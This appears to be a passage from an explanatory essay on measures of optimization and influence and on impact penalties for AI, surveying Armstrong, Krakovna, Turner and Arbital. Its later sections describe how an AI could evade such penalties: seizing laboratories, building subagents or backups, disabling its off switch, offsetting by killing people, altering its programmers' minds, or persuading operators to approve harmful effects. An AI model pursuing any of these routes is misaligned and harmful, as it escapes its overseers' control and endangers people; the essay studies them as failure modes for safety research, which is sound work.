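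Their impossibility result says that a measure with the first six properties does little more than report expected utility. Convex-linearity means that we can score each outcome separately and take the average. By strict monotonicity, these averages must rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores and the utilities can differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The fourth property sets the zero point at the default, which leaves

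$$\text{OP} = \frac{E_{p_a}(u) - E_p(u)}{c}$$

where c is a positive unit that may depend on the default and the utilities, but not on what the system did. For example, c could be the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. With c equal to 1, the steerer scores 0.805, which is just its gain in expected utility.

The last property is informal, so this isn't a proof that no satisfactory measure exists. A cleverly chosen c might still reveal something interesting. MacDermott and Oldenziel consider the result moderately strong evidence against it, and each proposal they examined lacks at least one of the first six properties:

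| Measure | Properties it lacks |
|---|---|
| Average optimization power | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Optimization power weighted by utility | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Altair's measure | Translation invariance |
| Garrabrant's measure | Convex-linearity |

Average optimization power can be higher for a worse gamble. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always achieves the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A system that achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The score can also jump when a utility changes slightly. If slot 2 on the wheel were worth 0.999, reaching slot 1 would score 3 bits, but raising slot 2 to exactly 1 would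 reduce this to 2 bits.

The version weighted by utility is based on the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured relative to the worst outcome. On our wheel, all the expected utility comes from slot 1, so the share is 100% whether or not the wheel lands there, and every system scores 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that even when the scores are positive, adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make them as small as we like, because the system then gets almost no credit for anything except avoiding that outcome.

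Altair's measure depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we call the two utilities 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, the steerer's score falls from 6.44 to 0.008. Wentworth's way of turning utility into bits similarly depends on an arbitrary unit. He showed that maximizing any utility function is equivalent to reducing the number of bits needed to encode outcomes in a suitable code, but each bit saved is one unit of utility. The steerer saves 0.805 bits if we call slot 1's utility 1, and 80.5 bits if we call it 100.

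Garrabrant's measure is the only one in the table with the first five properties, and it lacks the sixth. Suppose a machine tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to act as the steerer or the scatterer. The average of their scores is 1.41 bits, but the machine scores only 0.52, because an occasional failure is easy to match and most of the steerer's score came from making failures rare. This may be reasonable if we are grading reliability, but it means we can't score individual results and average them later, as we can with Yudkowsky's measure.

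MacDermott and Oldenziel also doubted the whole approach, which they had modeled on information theory. They noted that utility may already measure optimization directly, whereas probability doesn't directly measure information. They left open how a measure should score a sequence of steps, where one might want the scores for independent steps to add up.

### Measuring influence

Other measures ask what a system's actions could bring about, without ranking the results. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later:

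$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, so the formula gives the most information the agent could send through the world to the later sensor reading. An agent whose actions do nothing has 0 bits, and one that can reliably choose among N distinguishable states has log₂N bits.

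Suppose the steerer can aim at any slot, not only slot 1, with the same 93% accuracy. Its empowerment is then 2.44 bits, which is 3 bits minus the 0.56 lost to errors. The scatterer's empowerment is 0 because the wheel is equally likely to end up anywhere, however the scatterer pushes it. The brick's is also 0, so empowerment separates the brick from the steerer without a ranking.

But empowerment depends on which actions are available, not on how the agent chooses among them. With the same controls, the steerer's empowerment would still be 2.44 bits if it chose by flipping a coin or never touched the wheel. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of reward.

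The butterfly's empowerment score depends on how precisely we specify the starting state of the world. If we specify the atmosphere's exact state and it is deterministic, flapping and not flapping lead to different weather, so the butterfly scores 1 bit if the sensors record enough detail. If we specify only the broad weather pattern and average over the details, knowing whether the butterfly flapped gives us almost no help in predicting the weather a month later, and the score is close to 0. A measure of influence can therefore count the butterfly as powerful unless the starting state is no more detailed than what someone choosing the flap could know.

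Philosophers of biology measure something similar. In 2010 Woodward described a kind of *causal specificity*, in which many different settings of a cause lead to many different effects. A dial that can send the wheel to any slot is more specific than a switch that only releases the brake. In *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues quantified this as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. They used it to compare DNA's coding sequence with other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA.

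They also showed that specificity is undefined until we choose a probability distribution over the settings of the cause. For example, a bomb's fuse can be lit or unlit. If we light it in half of our trials, its specificity is 1 bit, but if we light it once in 1,000 trials, its specificity is only about 0.01 bits. Empowerment is calculated using whichever distribution gives the most bits, so we don't have to choose one.

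Either way, the fuse's score never exceeds 1 bit, however much explosive there is. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores whether measures of this kind can clarify a distinction biologists make between causes. A *permissive* cause sets off a complex process without specifying its details, as when the presence of a protein triggers the growth of an entire body part. An *instructive* cause does more to determine what develops. The distinction is useful for amplifiers because it separates the size of an effect from the number of effects someone could choose among.

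Specificity doesn't show whether anyone is choosing, though. If each of the dial's eight settings leads to a different slot, the dial has 3 bits whether a person sets it with a slot in mind or a loose screw turns it at random. A dial with sixteen settings, two for each slot, also has 3 bits, so mutual information doesn't capture whether only one setting produces each effect.

### Whether the outcome reveals the goal

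In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong argued that the most important thing to know about an unrestrained superintelligent AI is its motivation. We can't predict Deep Blue's chess moves, but we know that we will lose. If an AI has little impact, its motivation shouldn't matter much for predicting the future. This suggests that a system steers to the extent that learning its goal helps us predict the outcome.

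Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a quantity that fits this description. They consider a robot helping a person whose goal it doesn't know, and define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. They prove that it lies between two other quantities:

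$$\text{floor set by attainment} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

The upper limit holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than those actions could convey. The lower limit comes from *attainment*, the chance that the person would achieve each possible goal if they pursued it. If the person usually achieves their goal, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer can usually guess the goal by seeing which one was achieved.

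Neither limit holds in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps. A robot can connect the person's controls to a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 choices per step, 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. But goal revelation is 0, and the person never achieves anything they want.

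The robot can instead let the person reach any of the four goals. The person could reach one at any of the three steps, or never, so there are only 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits of empowerment. But the person always succeeds, and the outcome reveals the full 2 bits of information about which goal they had. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the useless switches.

Goal revelation also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure whether a person gets what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time, with failures that look the same for both. The outcome reveals the goal 90% of the time, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each request delivers the other result, the person's chance of success falls from 90% to 0. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the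 swap can work out the goal from the outcome just as often as before.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower limit, for goals that may overlap. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. We could estimate this limit from records of real interactions. For a steerer with eight possible goals, the two rates are 93% and 12.5%, and the limit is 2.44 bits. But the limit is also positive, at 0.19 bits, for a system that never reaches the goal it was given, because consistent failure is informative. We must therefore record separately whether the success rate is above or below chance.

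These examples were built to make the quantities differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in less contrived cases by simulating 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states to choose from. Every outcome was a possible goal and nothing swapped the wires, which ruled out both failures in advance. Even so, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in only 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor were highest in the same state in 42%. The disagreements were mostly small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at about the 96th percentile for revelation.

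One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether we could avoid guessing a system's goal by scoring the system on every possible goal and taking the highest score. The commenter then noted that every system would seem to want the laws of physics to hold, and to be succeeding perfectly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove that their measure rules out such cases. The measure scores how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. If the decisions can't affect the goal, every way of acting serves it equally well, so assuming the goal doesn't improve the prediction and the score is 0.

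That is clearly the right answer for the laws of physics, but it is less clear for a backup. If a perfect controller corrects whatever the backup does, the backup can't affect where the wheel ends up, however carefully it aims. We can't learn anything about the backup's goal from scores on that wheel unless we remove the perfect controller.

### What a measure needs to include

The brick example shows why a measure needs a stated ranking or target. Without one, jamming the wheel at slot 5 scores higher than bringing it to slot 1 on 93% of runs. Measures of influence have the same problem in the swapped-wires example, where all the goals are present but the measures don't check whether the outcome matches the right one.

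A measure also needs a stated grouping of outcomes, or the board of useless switches scores higher than the helpful robot. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into empowerment by adding a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent wants to control. A sensor that ignored the switches would reduce the board's score from 9 bits to 0. Grouping also affects optimization power. We treated slots 2 to 8 as equally bad, but if we rank all eight slots separately, the scatterer's average rises from 0.375 bits to 1.09 even though its behavior is unchanged.

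Suppose the brick jams the wheel at slot 1 instead of slot 5. It now has 3 bits of optimization power, more than the steerer, and an infinite score on Garrabrant's measure. To tell the brick from a steerer, we need to vary something that only a steerer would respond to. Spinning the wheel harder won't work, because the brick stops the wheel anyway. But we could, for example, repaint the numbers before each run, so that slot 1 is equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. A steerer that reads the numbers still averages 2.79 bits, while the brick falls to 0.375, the same as the scatterer.

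With Garrabrant's measure, we have to combine the runs before scoring them. The brick then does no better than the default and scores 0. If we scored each arrangement of the numbers separately, the brick's average score would be infinite because of the one that happened to suit it.

Varying the disturbances isn't enough to tell impact and optimization apart unless the measure also ranks the outcomes. Bostock's measure, for example, gives the same score for holding the wheel steady at slot 5 as at slot 1.

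The backup shows why we need two baselines, one with the other controllers and one without. For the second, we must remove the other controllers from both of the worlds we compare. If we removed them only from the default, a bystander who watched another controller turn the wheel would score 2.83 bits for it. Here are the scores on Garrabrant's measure when we do this correctly, including a case in which two people must turn their keys together to bring the wheel to slot 1 with 93% reliability:

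| System | Others present in both worlds | Others absent from both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Steerer that nobody else helps or replaces | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Backup | 0 | 2.83 |
| Holder of one of two keys | 2.83 | 0 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a different pair of scores, but either column alone would give the bystander the same score as the backup or the key holder. A single number for the share of credit, such as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, can't preserve all of these differences.

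A measure with all four features still wouldn't show how difficult the steering was. Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems. The first is to find the number that, added to a known number, gives a required total. The second is to find true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. We can set them up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a machine that solves the second.

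## Can a penalty on impact restrain a strong optimizer?

Armstrong designed his impact metrics to restrain AI systems rather than grade them. We may never list everything a powerful system must leave alone, but perhaps we can tell it to leave nearly everything as it would otherwise have been. An *impact penalty* lowers a system's score in proportion to how much the system changes the world relative to a baseline.

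### An objective minus a penalty

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* writes the system's full objective as

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u measures success at the assigned task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To make that a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through something that has a tiny chance of blocking it, such as an unstable gas. They also cap u, because an AI that scored a point for every paperclip might accept a large penalty to make enough paperclips.

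Suppose the task is to cure one patient's cancer, and the AI has three plans:

| Plan | Task score (u) | Impact (R) | Total if μ = 0 | Total if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a known drug | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Seize every cancer laboratory in the world | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The penalty makes the AI use the drug instead of seizing the laboratories. It changes the choice only because R differs between the plans. If all three plans had the same R, subtracting it would lower every total equally, and the AI would still seize the laboratories.

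The AI's choice also depends on the weight μ. In this example it uses the drug for any μ between about 0.14 and 9, and does nothing above 9. But Armstrong and Levinstein worry that anything an AI visibly achieves may have a large impact, because people will report it, discuss it and perhaps change their policies in response. Suppose this raises the drug's R from 0.1 to 0.75. Then the AI won't use the drug at any value of μ. If its designers start with a high μ and gradually lower it, the AI does nothing until μ reaches 1.25, and then it seizes the laboratories. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower μ a million times with no result and then jump past the safe range.

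Some proposals try to exempt the effect that people want from the impact penalty. In one example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random process picks the stock instead, and its pick has a 1/1,000 chance of outperforming all the others. If the chosen stock does outperform the others, someone announces it, and the penalty compares only worlds in which that announcement occurs. The AI is then penalized for differences between its world and one in which a random pick happened to win. This lets the AI raise the chance of winning from 1/1,000 to near certainty, which is about 10 bits of optimization, without being penalized for it. Taking over the stock exchange to get the same result would still incur a large penalty.

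Exemptions are harder to write for less tidy tasks. Arbital gives the example of an AI asked to paint all cars pink. People will notice the new colour, and an exemption for everything that follows from the painting would allow this, but it would also allow pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished. Exempting only the harmless consequences would bring us back to specifying what matters to people.

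### When every plan has the maximum impact

A measure that counts every physical difference gives all plans the same R. Twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms on the far side of the galaxy, so if any effect counts in full, every plan counts as changing everything. Arbital points out that chaos can also push a measure to its maximum. If merely running the AI will rearrange next year's weather, the AI incurs no extra penalty for choosing the new weather, or for destroying a target with lightning.

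Suppose R is 1 for all three plans in the cancer example, because even an idle computer warms the air around it. With μ at 1, the totals are −1 for doing nothing, −0.1 for the drug and 0 for seizing the laboratories. If the baseline is changed to an idle AI, doing nothing has an R of 0, but the other two plans still have an R of 1. The AI does nothing if μ is above 1 and seizes the laboratories if μ is below 1, so it still never uses the drug.

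Krakovna and colleagues produced a small version of this failure in their simulated sushi restaurant. The conveyor belt moves regardless of what the agent does, so the room can never return to its starting state. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable therefore always stayed at its maximum of 1, and the agent behaved much as it did with no penalty.

If the penalty R compares probabilities instead of outcomes, it excludes the AI's effects on the weather as long as the AI can't predict them. But a stronger system may be able to predict effects that a weaker one can't. Suppose an AI can tell that its answer to a mathematical question will lead to a new source of energy, and that refusing to answer will alert the researchers to the question's importance. Both choices then have a large foreseeable impact, so the penalty may hardly distinguish them.

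An impact penalty could also appear to work during training and fail later. The AI might at first have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things. Arbital warns that it could later adopt a model in which every action affects everything. The penalty would then stop influencing its choices, possibly after the AI had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

### When another AI would do the same work

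A penalty can also fail because a drastic plan has an R close to zero. Suppose two AIs share the job of curing the patient, and if either does nothing, the other will take over the whole job. Each expects the other to seize the laboratories, so each can reason that they will be seized whatever it does and that its own part in seizing them has an R of about 0. The total for that plan then rises from 0.2 to about 1, which is higher than the drug's 0.8. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.

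The failure depends on what the AIs expect of each other. If each expected the other to use the drug, seizing the laboratories would still make a large difference and carry nearly the full penalty. But a single AI might be able to create the expectations needed for the failure by building its own backup. The penalty for building it seems small, because the pair will only do what the first AI would have done alone. On the next task, each has a backup and can act with almost no penalty.

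We could penalize the AI for this when it builds the backup, by counting effects on the penalties for its later tasks. Arbital notes that the AI would then have a reason to lower those penalties in other ways, such as by influencing its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

Another remedy is to calculate each AI's impact as if the other did not exist. With the backup removed from both worlds, seizing the laboratories has an R of 0.8 again. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making AIs indifferent to one another for a related reason: many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together.

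But this leaves a different gap, which Armstrong and Levinstein put to use in another example. An asteroid is approaching, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at it. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each calculates its impact as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and the coordinate would change almost nothing. Both therefore give the right coordinate at almost no penalty, and together they save the Earth. (The arrangement works only if they can't observe each other. A robot that could see its partner at work while having to assume that the partner was off might do anything.)

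Alice and Bob are like two people who must turn their keys together, and the same gap would let two AIs do something terrible together if neither could do it alone. If the baseline includes the other AI, the penalty misses harm that the other AI would have caused anyway, and if the baseline leaves it out, the penalty misses harm that requires both. We could calculate R both ways and penalize the AI for the larger result. This would work for two AIs, but an AI with 19 others around it would have to consider 524,288 combinations of the others being present or absent.

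### Holding the world on course

After Armstrong proposed his first impact metrics in 2012, Yudkowsky objected that a penalty covering the whole world could give an AI a reason to seize power. If its existence disturbed the world, the AI might spread tiny machines everywhere to force events back onto the course they would have taken without the AI. In one of his examples, an AI answers a mathematical question, and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To restore the original outcome, the AI breaks out of its confinement and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as possible.

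One reply is that if u can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. As long as the measure detects the machines and penalizes them by more than 1, the AI would rather do nothing than release them. Armstrong also proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't take over and then avoid the penalty by putting everything back.

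This reply works if doing nothing incurs almost no penalty. But if the measure counts chaotic effects, even an idle AI is penalized for disturbing the weather, and controlling the weather might be the only way to reduce the penalty. Arbital lists several plans of this kind, including one in which the AI alters its programmers' minds so that they act as they would have if it had stayed idle.

*Offsetting* is a more limited version of the problem, in which the AI completes its task and then cancels the results. For example, an AI that cures cancer lowers the death rate below the baseline. It could bring the rate back up by killing as many people as the cure saves.

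We can't forbid all offsetting, because sometimes we want it. If an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant, it should prevent the shutdown from releasing radioactive material. Both the killings and the containment bring the world closer to its baseline, so penalizing distance from the baseline encourages both.

### From what happens to what remains possible

These failures led researchers to consider measuring lost opportunities instead of physical changes. The simplest such measure is *unreachability*, or how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as an agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without increasing the penalty.

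Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to solve this problem. It considers every possible state s and asks how much harder s is to reach from the current state, s<sub>t</sub>, than from the baseline state, s′<sub>t</sub>:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

R now stands for reachability, not impact. In the simplest version, when nothing is random, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can ever get from x to y and 0 if it can't. A *discounted* version also reduces reachability for each step the agent needs to get there.

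Suppose a room contains 100 vases that nobody can mend, and a state records only which vases are intact. While all are intact, the agent can reach every combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of the combinations, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking ten gives about 0.999. This is better than unreachability, but breaking the last 90 vases still adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could spread the penalty more evenly.

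In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which considers goals instead of states. It uses a set 𝓡 of *auxiliary goals*, which need have nothing to do with the agent's task, and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve them has changed:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

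V<sub>r</sub>(s) is the best score the agent could get on goal r if it started from s and pursued nothing else. Suppose there is one goal for each of the 100 vases, worth 1 if that vase stays intact and 0 if it breaks. Breaking one vase then adds 0.01 to the penalty, and breaking all of them adds 1. The penalty grows in proportion to the damage, but only because we chose goals about vases.

Turner illustrates the difference between the two measures with an action that rotates a distant shell of the universe nobody can ever reach. Afterward, no state with the shell in its old position is reachable, so relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, which is at least as high as the penalty for ruining the Earth. But the rotation makes no difference to most goals people might have, whereas ruining the Earth makes an enormous difference to them.

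The attainable utility penalty counts both gains and losses, whereas the relative reachability penalty counts only losses. An AI that seized the world's laboratories would be better able to pursue many goals besides curing one patient. Penalizing gains therefore discourages it from acquiring power, even if it hasn't yet used that power to change anything else.

### Experiments in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures in simulated rooms made of a few squares. The agent learned by trial and error, keeping a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, taking fewer random actions as it went and none in the last 1,000. At each step it received its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight. The researchers averaged the results of 20 runs on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the unwanted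 behavior the room was designed to test for.

In the sushi room, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the unwanted behavior was to take the customer's dish off the belt on the way. In the vase room, it earned 50 points for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the unwanted behavior was to collect the reward and then put the vase back. In the third room, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, while a slightly longer route left it movable. The results for discounted relative reachability depended on the baseline:

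| Room | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. With inaction as the baseline, it rescued the vase, then put it back to escape the continuing penalty for the rescue. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, it did neither. Attainable utility gave nearly the same results. Unreachability scored 0 in the box room with every baseline, because even the careful route was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

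Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi room, 0.98 in the vase room and 0 in the box room. A penalty was therefore essential in the box room, but in the other two rooms, the wrong penalty reduced a fairly safe agent's score to 0.

In a further test, the agent could disable its own off switch, which would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. Disabling the switch counts as a gain because an agent that stays on can do more than one that is switched off. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also prevent an agent from making improvements that people want.

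These results are less encouraging for strong optimizers than they look in the table. For each penalty in each room, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a separate score for what the designer really wanted, which the agent never saw. Someone who could calculate that score for a powerful AI in the real world would hardly need an impact penalty, and trying values that are too low could be disastrous.

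Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds. A world with 100 vases already has about 10<sup>30</sup> states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. An agent might have the task of creating certain patterns of cells, and damage to other patterns that didn't affect its reward counted as a side effect. The penalty used only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, but the agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This showed that the method can work outside tiny rooms, but the experiments didn't test an agent capable of looking for ways around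 the penalty.

### Which problems the newer measures solve

Stepwise inaction largely solves harmful offsetting, because undoing an earlier action no longer reduces the penalty. But it can discourage repairs. Suppose an agent has put a vase on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues penalize it for the eventual damage by simulating the future from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent idle in each. If the agent then takes the vase off, it departs from a baseline in which the vase breaks. Attainable utility penalizes it a second time, for saving the vase. Relative reachability doesn't, because saving the vase only adds to the states the agent can reach.

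A related problem arises when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, then at almost any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A better baseline would have the agent follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

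The newer measures also reduce the incentive to keep the world from changing. A system that could control all the weather on Earth would be useful for many goals, so attainable utility would heavily penalize building one. Relative reachability might not penalize it at all, as long as the system kept every existing option open.

Chaos is still a problem for relative reachability if states include every detail. Any two actions lead to different arrangements of air molecules, and each action makes most of the exact futures allowed by the other unreachable. Attainable utility avoids this if the auxiliary goals concern things like vases. If we choose goals at random from all those possible in a detailed description, most will concern the positions of molecules, and the penalty will mainly measure changes that nobody cares about. SafeLife's random goal worked on a board of cells with far less irrelevant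 detail.

Neither measure solves the backup problem. If another AI would produce the same world anyway, the same states remain reachable and the same goals achievable whether or not the first AI acts. The penalty would apply only if acting gave the first AI some control that the other AI would otherwise have had.

Attainable utility also creates a new problem, because it measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Armstrong objected that the agent could build a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf. The subagent could pursue the original task with no penalty of its own and become extremely powerful. It could avoid raising the first agent's penalty by restricting that agent so that its abilities stayed close to the baseline. Relative reachability has the same weakness if it considers only the states that the first agent can reach.

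We could count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but then we need a measure that can detect a subagent when the agent builds one. That may be difficult if the subagent is software on someone else's computer, or a company the agent has persuaded people to start. Arbital raises the same concern about low-impact AIs in general, which may not aim for the systems they build to have a low impact too.

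### Restricting effects or restricting the search

An imperfect penalty may still be useful. A designer who has specified a task slightly wrongly will often be better off with an AI that completes it with few side effects than with one that changes the world drastically to gain a few more points. A penalty might also be a sensible precaution while people are testing a new system and don't yet know what it will do.

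How much protection an impact penalty offers depends on how hard the AI searches. Suppose every plan the AI considers is harmful, and the measure correctly assigns a high R to all but one in a million such plans. If the AI considers ten plans, the chance that the measure has missed one is only about 1 in 100,000. If it considers ten million, it will probably find around ten harmful plans with a low R. If those plans also score well on the task, the AI will choose one of them. The same measure can therefore be reliable for a weak optimizer and almost useless for a strong one.

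The main argument that penalties don't address what makes an optimizer dangerous is that they penalize effects but leave the AI searching as hard as before, now for plans that score well on both the task and the penalty. *Quantilization*, which Krakovna and colleagues mention as another approach, limits the search instead. The AI picks at random from the best plans, such as the top 1%, rather than always choosing the best one. Among ten million plans, the top 1% is 100,000. If ten of those are harmful plans that the measure has missed and the rest are safe, the chance of picking a harmful one is only 1 in 10,000. The AI performs somewhat worse as a result, and the method fails if most of the top plans are harmful.

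Some critics doubt that a good enough measure is possible. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is hard for a measure to avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work, all at once. In a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), Turner wrote that he no longer used his own list of requirements as a guide, though he thought Shah's three were about right. The third may be the hardest to combine with the others. Lowering μ makes a system more useful, so competition could push developers toward the point where the penalty stops working.

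A penalty might also do little to prevent dangers that build up slowly. People could come to rely on AI systems for one decision after another until they can no longer manage without them, even if each step has a small impact and is welcome at the time.

Arbital suggests a less ambitious use: listing the effects of a proposed plan in order of size and showing the largest to human operators. The operators could approve the effects they want, such as cancer patients noticing that they feel better, and reject the rest. This avoids some of the difficulties with penalties, because nobody has to find a safe value of μ, and people can judge whether an effect is harmful without defining harm in advance. Offsetting also becomes easier to catch, because the killings that keep the death rate constant would appear on the list as a separate effect.

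But the list is only as good as the measure used to rank it. If every effect gets the maximum score, the operators learn nothing from the order, and an effect that a backup AI hides may not appear near the top. The measure is more likely to stay reliable if the AI gains nothing from a low score. Once the AI needs the operators' approval to complete its task, though, it has a reason to look for plans whose worst effects the measure ranks too low, or to persuade the operators to approve effects they should reject.
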